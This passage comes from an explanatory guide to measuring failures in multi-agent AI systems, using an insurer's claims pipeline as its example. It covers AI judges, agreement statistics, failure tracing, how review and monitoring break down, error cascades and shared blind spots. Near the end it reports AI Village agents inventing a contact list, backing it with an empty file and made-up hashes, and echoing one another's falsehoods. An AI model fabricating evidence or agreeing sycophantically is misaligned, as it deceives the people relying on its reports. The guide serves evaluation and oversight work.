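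2. Draw a sample. It should include random logs, which show how common the failure is, and extra logs of suspected failures. If 2% of claims fail, 200 random logs will contain only about four failures.
3. Have at least two people label the sample independently, without seeing the judge's labels. If they often disagree, they should discuss why, improve the definition and label new logs.
4. Measure agreement, first between the people and then between the judge and their final labels. The logs in this step should be ones that nobody used to write the judge's instructions.
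5. Compare the result with a threshold that the insurer set beforehand. The threshold should be stricter if the judge's label will release a payment than if it only moves a claim up the reading list.
6. Repeat the check when the system or the judge changes. Reid and colleagues mention changes to the tasks, the connections between agents, the agents' models and the judge's own model.

The definition can matter more than the choice of judge. In Caban's study, one person and three language models agreed closely about which statistic a paper had used, a fact printed in the paper, but much less about whether that statistic suited the paper's study.

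### When 96% agreement means almost nothing

Two readers will agree some of the time by luck, especially if both give most logs the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of logs on which the readers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reader uses each label.

Suppose a person and an AI judge check the same 100 logs for missing information. Each flags 40 logs, and they both flag 30 of the same ones. They then check 1,000 other logs for payments to the wrong account. Each flags 20, but they both flag only one of the same logs.

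| | Missing information | Wrong account |
|---|---|---|
| Both report a failure | 30 | 1 |
| Only the person does | 10 | 19 |
| Only the judge does | 10 | 19 |
| Neither does | 50 | 961 |
| Raw agreement, *p*ₒ | 80% | 96.2% |
| Agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ | 52% | 96.08% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.03 |

For missing information, chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52, so kappa is 0.28/0.48, or 0.58. Raw agreement is higher for wrong accounts, but nearly all of it comes from claims where nothing went wrong, and the judge misses 19 of 20 failures.

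The same thing can happen when successes are rare. In Naagarajan and Streif's customer service runs, 596 of 660 failed, and an AI judge labelled 99% of all runs as failures. Labelling every run a failure would have been correct 90% of the time. The judge's confidence scores ranked the runs no better than chance.

Kappa's weakness is that it depends on how common failures are in the sample. Consider a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good claims. If half the sample are failures, its kappa is 0.85. If 1% are failures, as might happen in live use, its kappa is about 0.25, although its error rates are the same. The insurer should use the extra failures in its sample to estimate what share of failures the judge catches and what share of good claims it wrongly flags, then calculate what those rates would mean in live use.

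A judge with a kappa of 0.25 can also be useful. If 100 of 10,000 claims were failures, this judge would flag 585 claims, including 90 of the failures. People could then find 90% of the failures by reading less than 6% of the claims. Naagarajan and Streif likewise recommend using such monitors to rank runs for human review, not to replace it.

### Choosing a statistic and a threshold

Cohen's kappa is only for two fixed readers who both put every log into unordered categories. An insurer with five reviewers, each of whom reads whichever logs they have time for, should use Krippendorff's alpha, which works with missing labels and a varying number of readers:

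α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the disagreement between the readers, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is also better for ratings on a scale, because it can treat severity ratings of 4 and 5 out of 5 as closer than ratings of 1 and 5. Ordinary kappa counts both pairs as complete disagreement. Fleiss' kappa is enough when three or more readers all put every log into unordered categories. None of these is suitable for comparing five runs of one judge, because that tests whether the judge is consistent, not whether anyone else agrees with it.

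Caban examined 55 papers on the evaluation of agents and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Only 11 used a suitable statistic and explained the choice. The other 80% would then have some problem, but that figure is less certain, because the study's four readers put it anywhere from 61% to 84% and five of the papers had no ratings to report. Caban also chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of problem, so the percentages are not estimates for the whole field.

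Caban proposes a minimum alpha that depends on the consequences:

| Use of the labels | Proposed minimum alpha |
|---|---|
| Exploring what a system can do | 0.67 |
| Scoring safety, bias, fairness or risk | 0.70 |
| Deciding on deployment or legal compliance | 0.80 |

These thresholds are proposals, not an established standard for AI. The lowest comes from Klaus Krippendorff's guidance for analysing texts, and Caban suggested 0.70 and 0.80 for these purposes. Expert readers do not always reach them. In Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, experts who independently traced failures in agent logs reached an alpha of 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step. If people fall short, the insurer should first try to improve the definition, because lowering the threshold would hide the problem.

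### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

An insurer can know that a claim failed without knowing what to repair. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. To identify one, an analyst imagines replacing the mistaken action with a correct one, keeping everything before it the same and letting the later steps adjust. If several mistakes qualify, the analyst chooses the earliest.

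When the intake agent reads $1,200 as $12,000, that misreading is the decisive error under this definition. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, if a later agent is responsible for catching such mistakes, the missed check is decisive, because the failure could still have been avoided until that agent missed the mistake. The insurer would then blame the assessment agent if its job includes checking amounts against the invoice. The insurer should choose one definition before anyone starts labelling.

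Tracing often fails because many logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues examined Who&When, a set of 184 failure logs that Zhang and colleagues published, and concluded that developers could not reliably trace at least 21% of the failures from such logs. In their own tests, an AI judge found the right step in 17% of failures when it had only the agents' outputs, and in 30% when it also had each agent's inputs and a description of the system. The insurer should therefore record each agent's full input, prompt and tools at every step, along with the raw result of every tool call. It should also restrict access to these logs, because they will contain claimants' private details.

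Experts can disagree about the decisive step even when they have a complete log. In a study by In and colleagues, three experts marked every step that they thought had contributed to a failure. All three agreed on only 16% of the marked steps, and 56% had just one vote. The disagreement can be reasonable. For example, one expert may think an agent should have searched the web first, while another thinks it was fine to start by writing code. In and colleagues suggest ranking the steps by number of votes instead of forcing a single answer.

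Other failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs to find an action after which success was no longer possible, and found one in only 66. In most of the other runs, the agent stopped or passed the customer to a person while it could still have finished the task. There is also no decisive step when the assessment agent and the fraud agent each leave a borderline claim to the other. A tool that must always pick one step will still pick one for these claims, and the insurer may then rewrite the prompt of an agent that did what it was told.

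### How well automated tracing works

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested methods for finding which agent caused a failure and at which step. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time. A different method was best at finding the step, but it was right only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy for the exact step was close to zero.

The tools have since improved a lot. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, had a model map which agent reused whose work, then follow the map backwards from the failure while checking the original log. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, also mapped how steps depend on each other and traced how each suspicious step affected later ones. The table gives their best results for each set of logs.

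| Study | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues, August 2026 | Who&When, teams generated by an algorithm | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues, August 2026 | Who&When, a team designed by people | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Deng and colleagues, October 2026 | Who&When, both kinds | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, October 2026 | Who&When Pro, 300 text logs | 85.4% | 80.3% |

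A log's layout can matter as much as the model that reads it. Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent under one heading without changing the content. This raised DeepSeek-V3.2's step accuracy from 20% to 45%, though the stronger model Opus 5 gained only about 2 points. The insurer can make this change easily.

The 80% in the last row is probably too high for real failures. *ReCast* (2026) explains that each failed run in Who&When Pro was a successful run until one known error was inserted. The faulty step is therefore known, but the inserted error can leave clues that a natural failure would not. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-counting program that looked at each step's reasoning separately, so it could not compare steps. In the two systems that recorded reasoning, it found the faulty step in 95% and 100% of runs. On another benchmark, a similar program found 66%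 of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48% of the planted errors and 55% of the natural ones, so which of the two ranks higher depends on the kind of failure in the test.

A judge can also score well by guessing from a step's position in the log. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time in their data, because the labels for unfinished tasks usually marked that step. Guessing can also raise accuracy at naming the agent, since there are only a few agents to choose from. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports a judge that named the right agent in 60% of failures but the right step in only 7%, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong step.

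Replaying the run avoids the need for labels. In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a model reads a failed run by a single agent and proposes one replacement action. The researchers restore the situation just before that step, insert the new action and let the original agent continue five times. They do the same with the agent's original action, in case it would have succeeded on a second attempt. With the best of 13 models, the replacement raised the success rate by 51 percentage points across 62 failures. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model. The insurer could use this method in its sandbox, where it can restore the claim file and no money moves.

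Canale and Soulis also had five models supervise runs as they happened, with one chance to replace an action before it became irreversible. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing failures afterwards but the worst of the five at preventing them. An insurer that wants a judge to stop bad payments therefore has to test it on that task, even if it explains past failures well.

Until tracing is more reliable, it is safer to use the results in aggregate. When Zhang and colleagues added up each method's results across all failures of one system, every method identified the agent that caused the most failures, even though the methods were often wrong about individual runs. If a tool attributes 60 of 100 failed claims to the intake agent, the insurer has good reason to examine that agent first, but much less reason to trust the tool's result for any single claim.

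### Human reviewers who cannot keep up

Most of these methods end with a person reading what the judge flags. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues warn of oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". If the judge flags 117 of the insurer's 2,000 weekly claims, one reviewer with 38 hours a week has about 19 minutes for each flagged claim. If a storm brings in 8,000 claims and the judge flags the same share, the reviewer has less than 5 minutes for each, but the log will still show that a person approved every claim.

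The errors the insurer plants to test its reviewers, such as a real invoice with an extra zero in the amount, should resemble those the agents make and vary in difficulty. Reviewers should know that the insurer plants errors but not which claims contain them, and the payment service should block any of these claims they approve.

If reviewers catch 34 of 40 planted errors, their catch rate is 85%, with a 95% interval of about 71% to 93%. The insurer can use this rate to estimate how many real errors they miss. If reviewers found 17 in the same period, there were probably about 20 in total, so they missed about three. This assumes that planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones. Keeping planted errors rare also helps, because a reviewer who finds an error every hour may look more carefully than one who finds an error every week. At two a day, the insurer would need about a month to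 plant 40.

If reviewers catch 18 of 20 errors on quiet days but only 11 of 20 when the queue is long, more training is unlikely to fix the problem. The insurer needs more reviewers, fewer flags or a rule to hold claims when the queue is full.

Planting errors directly in the reviewers' queue doesn't test the judge, which may never flag those errors in real use. The insurer should therefore also plant errors at the start, in the claims that the intake agent reads. If it plants 40, the agents and the judge together correct or flag 32, and the reviewers miss 4 of those that reach them, the whole system has stopped 28, or 70%.

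## Measuring errors and misunderstandings that spread

If the claims system stops 28 of 40 planted errors, the insurer knows that 12 got through, but not how. A later agent may have used a wrong amount, misread a correct one, or assumed that another agent would check it. These failures need different fixes, so it helps to measure them separately.

| Failure | What happens | In the claims system |
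|---|---|---|
| Cascading failure | Later agents accept an error and build on it | The intake agent enters $12,000 for a $1,200 repair, and the other agents approve and pay it |
| Communication failure | A message leaves something out, or the receiver misreads it | The intake agent calls a claim "complete" because every page arrived, and the assessment agent takes this to mean that somebody checked the pages |
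| Deficient theory of mind | An agent wrongly assumes what another agent knows or will do | The assessment agent leaves a doubtful invoice to the fraud agent, which never received the photographs |
| Shared-understanding drift | Facts or terms that the agents share move away from reality | "Usually reliable" in a note about a repair shop gradually becomes "approved", and the agents stop checking its invoices |

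("Theory of mind" is the psychologists' term for working out what others know, want and will do.)

To tell these failures apart, an analyst can look for the point where things first went wrong. If a message was false when it was sent and the next agent used it, the failure is a cascade. If the message was true but incomplete or misread, it is a communication failure. Sometimes every message is fine, but one agent expected the wrong thing of another. Drift may have no such point, which makes it the hardest of the four to find in a log.

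### From 10,500 units to 105,000

Reid and colleagues illustrate cascades with an invented manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". The other agents do their jobs correctly, but they rely on that figure. The procurement agent places rush orders for enough materials to make 105,000 units, the production agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books trucks and warehouses in three states.

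The 2025 report's method for testing agents' capabilities has three steps.

1. Identify the capabilities whose failure would do the most damage. The forecasting agent has to read numbers from charts. The procurement and production agents have to notice a tenfold jump in orders, and the logistics agent has to check whether the factory could make that many units. Only the forecasting agent's capability prevents the error. The others stop it from spreading, and an analyst who worked from the agents' job descriptions could easily leave them out.
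2. Measure baseline performance. For the forecasting agent, this means a set of realistic charts with different styles, colours, scales, label positions and image quality. A high score on a general mathematics benchmark would say little about this task. The other agents need a set of past orders with some implausible ones mixed in.
3. Test robustness. The analyst can write the same number as "105K", "105,000", "105 000" and "105.000,00", and compare the error rates. If only the last format causes trouble, a small program that converts it may be a better repair than a new model.

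The third step can also reveal a capability that should have been on the list from the start, which the analyst then adds.

Next, the analyst injects the error. In a sandbox, one run gets 105,000 and an otherwise identical run gets 10,500. The difference in cost between them is the damage. Reid and colleagues call for a "financial amplification factor" but do not give a formula. One workable version is:

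amplification = final loss / loss after the first action based on the error

Suppose canceling the rush orders costs $300,000. The total rises to $500,000 if the factory has also changed its schedule, and to $600,000 once the trucks are booked. The factor is 2, but the separate amounts are more useful because they show that a check before the orders could save $600,000 and a check before the trucks only $100,000.

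The frequency of the error has to come from the baseline test, because this stress test, like others, does not measure it. If the forecasting agent makes such an error in 0.2% of reports, and the later agents miss 60% of those errors, the expected loss is 0.002 × 0.6 × $600,000, or $720 per report.

The analyst should also test a smaller injected error, such as 12,500 in place of 10,500. A tenfold jump is about the easiest error to notice, and later agents may miss the smaller one far more often.

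Reid and colleagues' test measures how long a manager takes to trace the problem, which they call "time to discovery". It would work better with several managers and a different error for each, since anyone who has seen the error before will go straight to the chart. The result is most useful when compared with a deadline. If suppliers allow free cancellation for two hours and managers typically need three to trace the problem, the company will still have to pay for the materials.

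### Where an error enters and where a check catches it

An error can do much more damage when it enters through an input that all the agents share. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, a factual error in the shared input lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while an error in one agent's input lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points. These figures are averages over six arrangements of agents, including voting and debate, where one misinformed agent is easier to outweigh than in a chain. Still, an insurer that tests its system only by injecting errors into single messages will probably underestimate the damage from a wrong entry in the claim file.

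An error also becomes harder to spot as agents work on it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes, a writer turned them into a report, and a reviewer checked the report without seeing the filings. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures just after the researcher's stage. A GPT-4o judge, also without access to the filings, flagged 72% of the errors at that point but only 51% in the final report. By then, the analyst might have used a wrong cost to calculate a growth rate, which the writer then put into a fluent sentence.

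A program then compared the agents' figures with reference data. With no checks, 60.7% of the errors survived, compared with 58.4% with one check after the last agent and 16.2% with a check after every agent. This somewhat understates the value of a final check, because the one tested could detect errors but not correct them, whereas a real company could send the report back.

The results for the individual checks are more informative. The first caught 75.4% of the errors and the second 51.7%, while the third caught 10.7%. If their misses had been independent, the three together would have caught:

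1 − (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893) ≈ 89%

They actually caught 76.9%, barely more than the first check alone, so they must have missed mostly the same errors. An insurer would probably do better to compare amounts with the original invoice at the first handoff and use a different kind of check later, such as a limit on plausible repair costs.

A check can also catch an error without repairing it. In 87 of 266 interventions, the check removed the wrong figure but the next agent did not use the correction, which left a gap in the report. The insurer should therefore count an error as repaired only when the right amount reaches the payment agent.

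A count of how far an error has spread can be too high or too low. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) found that an AI judge blamed agents for errors they were only reporting. If the fraud agent writes that "$12,000" contradicts the invoice, a judge that makes this mistake will record that the error has spread to that agent. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) acknowledges that strict criteria for when an agent has adopted an error can miss agents that partly accept a false premise or relax a constraint because of it. For example, the assessment agent might reject the $12,000 but become more willing to accept $3,000.

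### A planner, an executor and a critic

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tracked individual answers through a chain of three agents. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor answered it after seeing the planner's proposal, and a critic reviewed both. Because every question had a known answer, Barrak could record whether each agent corrected a wrong answer, made a correct one wrong or changed nothing.

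The study tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro in eight combinations on 673 questions from AGIEval (school and university exams), LogiQA (logic) and PythonIO (programming). On AGIEval, the planner's error rate was 7% for Gemini, 13% for Claude and 40% for GPT-4o. Barrak concludes that a planner's error rate is the strongest predictor of failure.

Reid and colleagues cite this study as evidence that later agents correct only a small fraction of earlier errors. The published repair rates do look small, at 1% to 10%. But they are shares of all the questions, and on most questions there was nothing to repair. Working from Barrak's accuracy figures and counts of planner errors gives a better picture:

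| Benchmark | Answers across the eight combinations | Wrong after the planner | Wrong at the end | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 2,104 | 377 | 228 | 40% |
| PythonIO | 1,016 | 46 | 28 | 39% |
| LogiQA | 2,264 | 478 | 427 | 11% |

(Barrak gives two accuracy figures for one LogiQA combination. The table uses the one that corresponds to a whole number of questions.)

So the later agents corrected many errors on two benchmarks and few on the third. The number corrected also depended on which model was the planner. With GPT-4o, wrong AGIEval answers fell from 213 to 84, while with Gemini they fell from 58 to 57. Gemini's remaining mistakes were presumably on hard questions that the other models could not answer either.

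An insurer that copies this method should use denominators that fit the question:

repair rate = wrong inputs corrected / wrong inputs received

harm rate = correct inputs spoiled / correct inputs received

Barrak also compared simple pipelines with "accountable" ones, in which agents handed over their work in a structured, validated form. Accuracy rose in 17 of 24 comparisons, by an average of about 17 points on PythonIO, 4 on AGIEval and 2 on LogiQA. The largest gain was for three Claude agents on PythonIO, from 61% to 98%.

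Most of that gain seems to have come before any handoff took place. Claude working alone got 54% of the PythonIO questions right. As the planner in the structured pipelines, it got 96% right, although a planner receives nothing from other agents. A different prompt or answer format could explain the difference. The study is therefore weaker evidence for structured handoffs than its headline figures suggest.

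The pipelines also cost two to three times as much as single models, and the slower ones took 20 to 25 seconds per question. On AGIEval, the best pipeline scored 93.5%, compared with 92.4% for Gemini alone.

### Messages that lose their meaning

A hypothetical power cut in the 2025 report shows how a true message can cause harm. An agent that manages the electricity grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is out of immediate danger but still fragile. The agent that writes public announcements interprets "stable" as "fixed" and tells residents to use power normally. They do, and the surge causes a worse blackout.

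Reid and colleagues suggest searching logs for ambiguous questions, ignored requests and information that never reached the agent that needed it. These can become measures:

| Measure | How to count it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for clarification | Share of deliberately ambiguous messages that lead the receiver to ask | An agent that questions everything scores 100%, so the test needs clear messages too |
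| Ignored questions | Share of questions that get no answer before the next action | A prompt reply may not answer the question |
| Missing information | Share of the facts a receiver needs that never reach it | A long message may contain every fact but bury the important one |
| Different interpretations | Share of messages that sender and receiver explain differently | An agent's explanation may not match what it acts on |

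To measure missing information, the insurer has to list the necessary facts before reading the log, because someone who starts with the log will only find problems with messages that were sent. The last measure is easier if each agent records both the message and what it inferred from it, as Reid and colleagues (2026) recommend.

It is also worth checking whether these measures predict harm. For the power cut example, Reid and colleagues propose varying the wording and maximum length of messages in a simulation, then seeing whether secondary blackouts are more common when technical terms go unclarified. The insurer can stop counting ignored questions if they turn out to be unrelated to wrong payments.

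### Free text and forms

The 2026 report's main remedy for communication failures is a structured handoff, in which agents pass requests to each other on a form. It gives the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on in a sentence that omits the departure city and class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. With a form, the empty fields would have made the booking agent stop and ask for the missing details.

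To find out whether a form helps, the insurer could run the same claims with free text, with a form, and with a form that a checker must approve. Without the unchecked form, the insurer could not tell whether an improvement came from the structure or from the checking. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) tests these three arrangements and keeps the prompts otherwise as similar as possible.

Summaries are especially likely to lose conditions on how a fact may be used. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used 36 scenarios in which one agent had to hand over both facts and restrictions, such as "for the scheduler only". A judge scored each restriction as 1 if it survived intact, 0.75 if paraphrased, 0.35 if weakened and 0 if absent. The average was about 0.80 in ordinary free-text handoffs and about 0.57 in handoffs limited to 25 words. Nearly all the operational facts survived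 the 25-word limit, so a measure that counted only missing facts would have shown almost no problem.

When the restriction on sharing a private detail was vague, such as "use discretion", the next agent leaked the detail in 73% of cases with GPT-5-mini and 50% with DeepSeek-R1-32B. Clear restrictions brought leakage below 15%. When a typed field listed who was allowed to see the detail, neither model leaked it in 48 tests each.

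The researchers had entered the correct answer in that field themselves. When they entered the wrong audience instead, the detail leaked in 44 of 48 cases, as often as with no restriction. A form can reveal an empty field or text where a number belongs, but not a wrong entry in the right format.

Two agents can also interpret the same field differently. Suppose a repair costs $1,200 and the policyholder has to pay the first $500. The intake agent subtracts the $500 and writes 700 under "amount". The assessment agent takes "amount" to mean the full cost, subtracts $500 again and approves $200. The policyholder is underpaid by $500, even though the form is complete and every entry is a number.

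The insurer can check for this by giving both agents the same 50 claims and having each fill in the form independently. If they disagree about "amount" on 15 claims, somebody needs to look at the invoices. The cause may be a misreading, but if the difference always equals the policyholder's share, the field needs a clearer name, such as "repair cost before deductible". Agreement is less informative when the agents share a model, because they may have made the same wrong guess.

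### Forecasting what another agent will do

In another of Reid and colleagues' invented examples, a retailer's sales agent predicts a 300% surge in demand for old game consoles. The inventory agent orders a huge number of them while the pricing agent raises the price by 250%. Demand collapses, and the consoles fill the warehouse. The inventory and pricing agents both understood the same forecast, but neither took account of how the other would respond to it.

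Reid and colleagues suggest a prediction test. Before each action, every agent writes one sentence forecasting what the others will do, and a separate program compares the forecasts with what happens. If the inventory agent writes that the pricing agent will probably lower its prices, the test reveals the problem before anyone orders a console. The researchers cite a similar mechanism in Hypothetical Minds, a 2024 system in which an agent generates several theories about another agent's strategy and keeps the ones that predict best.

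The share of correct forecasts has the same weakness as raw agreement between judges. If the fraud agent holds 5 of 100 claims, an assessment agent that always forecasts "no hold" will be right 95% of the time. It is better to ask for probabilities and use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

Here *pᵢ* is the forecast probability of a hold on claim *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the fraud agent holds the claim and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. Forecasting 5% for every claim scores 0.0475. An agent that forecasts 60% for the five held claims and 2% for the rest scores 0.0084, so it can evidently distinguish many of the held claims from the rest.

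The forecasting agent may score badly because it misunderstands its colleague or because the colleague is erratic. If the fraud agent holds the same claim in five of ten identical runs, nobody could forecast its decision reliably. The insurer should first measure how much the agent's decisions vary across identical runs.

A good score can also mislead. Reid and colleagues warn that agents may rely on memorised patterns of interaction and fail when something unusual happens. Two agents built on the same model might predict each other well only because each would do the same thing, and their scores could drop if the insurer changed one of the models. To test for this, the insurer can change the information the other agent receives. If it removes the photographs from the fraud agent's input, and the fraud agent then stops holding claims with mismatched damage, the assessment agent's forecasts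 should change too, provided it has been told that the photographs are gone.

A correct forecast also doesn't guarantee a sensible action. The inventory agent could predict the price rise and still order the consoles. Asking for a forecast may also make an agent consider the other agents when it otherwise wouldn't, so the insurer should run the same cases without forecasts and compare the results. If coordination is worse without them, this suggests that the request for forecasts was helping, and the forecast scores don't describe the system the insurer plans to deploy.

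### The contact list that never existed

The error about the AI Village's 93-person contact list began as a cascade and turned into drift. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event to celebrate a story they had written. The list was o3's invention, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 then created an empty file that made it look real. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, Sonnet named the file "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

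The four-day search produced more false evidence. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's help desk. Sonnet added three venues, and o3 added some media outlets. According to a model-written summary in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, o3 also gave SHA-256 hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, for files that did not exist.

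One of the people who tried to correct the agents, a staff member, explained that some sign-up responses the agents believed they had lost had never existed, and that one agent had probably made them up before the others recorded them in their memories. The corrections contradicted those memories, which each agent reread at the start of every session.

The agents came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but this variety helped little because the error did not depend on a shared blind spot. Different models are useful when they examine the evidence independently, but these agents read one another's messages and the same misleading file name. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, attributes the spread to "sycophantic agreement" and says it took up more than eight hours of every agent's time.

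Some fairly simple checks might have caught the error. A program could have compared the file's name with its contents and found no contacts where there should have been 93. A label recording that Sonnet created the file, when, and from what source would have shown later agents that it was not an export. Reid and colleagues suggest such labels, human-readable monitoring of shared files, and regular checks of the agents' facts against an outside source. They concede that none of these fully solves the problem. An agent can ignore a label, and a person who sees a suspicious file still has to get the correction into every agent's memory.

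Tekofsky describes the Village as an "existence proof, not a controlled experiment", so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens. The project later removed o3 for repeatedly spreading false information, and its late-2025 agents were noticeably more truthful. But drift can occur without an agent that invents things as freely as o3 did. Kozobarich explains in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that Village agents regularly condense their memories, and that the condensed version can keep a conclusion but omit the doubts about it.

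In one case, the charity Heifer International politely rejected the agents' tool for checking eligibility for benefits. The agents recorded the reply as a sign that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, the agents were telling people that the charity's teams used it to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

The insurer can measure this kind of drift by sampling, say, 50 facts from its agents' memories each week and comparing them with the original documents. It should count lost qualifications as well as false statements, because "probably covered" can become "covered" without any number changing. If 2 of 50 facts are wrong in the first week and 9 in the eighth, the agents' shared records are getting worse, even if no payment has gone wrong yet.

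The insurer should also test whether corrections last. Reid and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks measure how easily agents adopt a wrong answer, but not how firmly they hold on to it. In a sandbox, the insurer could plant 20 false notes about repair shops, let the agents use them for a day, and then correct each one. If the agents accept all 20 corrections but 6 of the false claims are back the next morning, the insurer should look for uncorrected copies.

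## Measuring false agreement among agents

An error that several agents repeat is hard to correct because their agreement looks like confirmation. Agreement is stronger evidence when the agents make mistakes independently.

Suppose three agents review every claim, and the insurer pays unless one of them objects. Each agent misses 10% of bad claims. If their errors are independent, all three miss a bad claim only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time.

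Now suppose half of each reviewer's misses come from one blind spot common to all three, such as a style of forged letterhead that they take for genuine. The blind spot covers 5% of bad claims, and all three miss every one of those. On the other 95% they err independently, each at a rate of 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%:

share that all three miss = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.01%

Three reviewers that share a blind spot all miss 5.01% of bad claims, about fifty times the 0.1% that three independent reviewers would all miss, although each reviewer still catches 90% of bad claims when tested alone. Adding a fourth reviewer with the same blind spot would lower the rate only to 5.00%, whereas adding a fourth independent reviewer to the independent group would lower its rate to 0.01%.

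### Two causes and a test to separate them

In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues describe two routes to false consensus: monoculture, which exists before the agents communicate, and conformity bias, which arises as they interact.

The 2025 report gives an invented example of each. In the first, five fraud-detection agents fine-tuned from the same base model all miss a new scheme because that model always misreads a certain phrasing. In the second, a panel of agents plans a product launch. One agent argues early for social media, and the rest agree and drop trade shows and business partnerships. Hiding the agents' answers from one another would not help the fraud-detection agents, but it might have kept the launch panel from dropping the other options.

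To tell the causes apart, the insurer can compare answers that agents give alone with answers they give after seeing the others. It might give 1,000 forged invoices to three reviewers, each starting afresh, and then repeat the exercise with the other two verdicts in view. The results could look like this:

| Condition | Forgeries that all three miss |
|---|---|
| Expected if errors were independent | 1 |
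| Alone | 50 |
| Alone, second run | 52 |
| After seeing the other verdicts | 85 |

The gap between 1 and about 50 comes from errors the agents already shared. The further rise to 85 comes mostly from conformity, and the second run with the agents working alone shows how much the count varies by chance. The insurer should also track individual invoices. If an agent objected to a forgery both times it worked alone but withdrew the objection after seeing two approvals, those approvals probably caused the change.

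Shared errors do not prove that a shared model caused them, since some forgeries would fool anybody. Running the same invoices through a different model helps to test whether the shared model is the cause. Checking the answer key also helps. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions that all 37 of its models got wrong and found that some of the agreement came from flaws in the test.

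### How often models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, mostly through two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42% against 13% at random. (Reid and colleagues quote the 60% as if it covered all the models, but it comes from the smaller leaderboard.)

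These percentages are calculated only from questions that both models got wrong, so they do not give the chance that two models fail together. When the only verdicts are "pay" and "hold", two wrong reviewers always agree, so the insurer needs to know how often both are wrong on the same claim.

Using models from different companies may add less variety than it seems to. On the 71-model leaderboard, having the same developer was associated with about 2 points more agreement on errors, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with about 5 points more. The best models from two rival companies may therefore be a poor choice for someone who wants models that make different mistakes.

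More recent models also fail on the same problems. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. An estimate based on how errors correlated between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%.

Pairs are a poor guide to groups, as a small example shows. Take 1,000 bad claims and three reviewers, each of whom misses 100.

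- In the first system, A and B both miss one set of 50 claims, A and C another 50, and B and C another 50. No claim gets past all three.
- In the second, all three miss the same 50 claims, and each misses 50 others alone. Fifty claims get past everyone.

Every pair of agents shares exactly 50 misses in both systems, so no pairwise statistic can distinguish them. The number of bad claims paid also depends on the decision rule. If the insurer pays whenever at least two of the three agents approve, the first system lets through 150 bad claims and the second lets through 50.

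The format of the test can also hide joint failures. Chen gave the models the same 79 science questions with and without answer options. There were 10 questions that every model got wrong without options, but none that every model got wrong with them. In a large group, at least one model will usually pick the right option by luck. These counts are small, but they are a good reason to have agents write down the amount due instead of choosing it from a list.

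For numerical estimates, such as the cost of a repair, a standard formula converts correlation into an equivalent number of independent opinions:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

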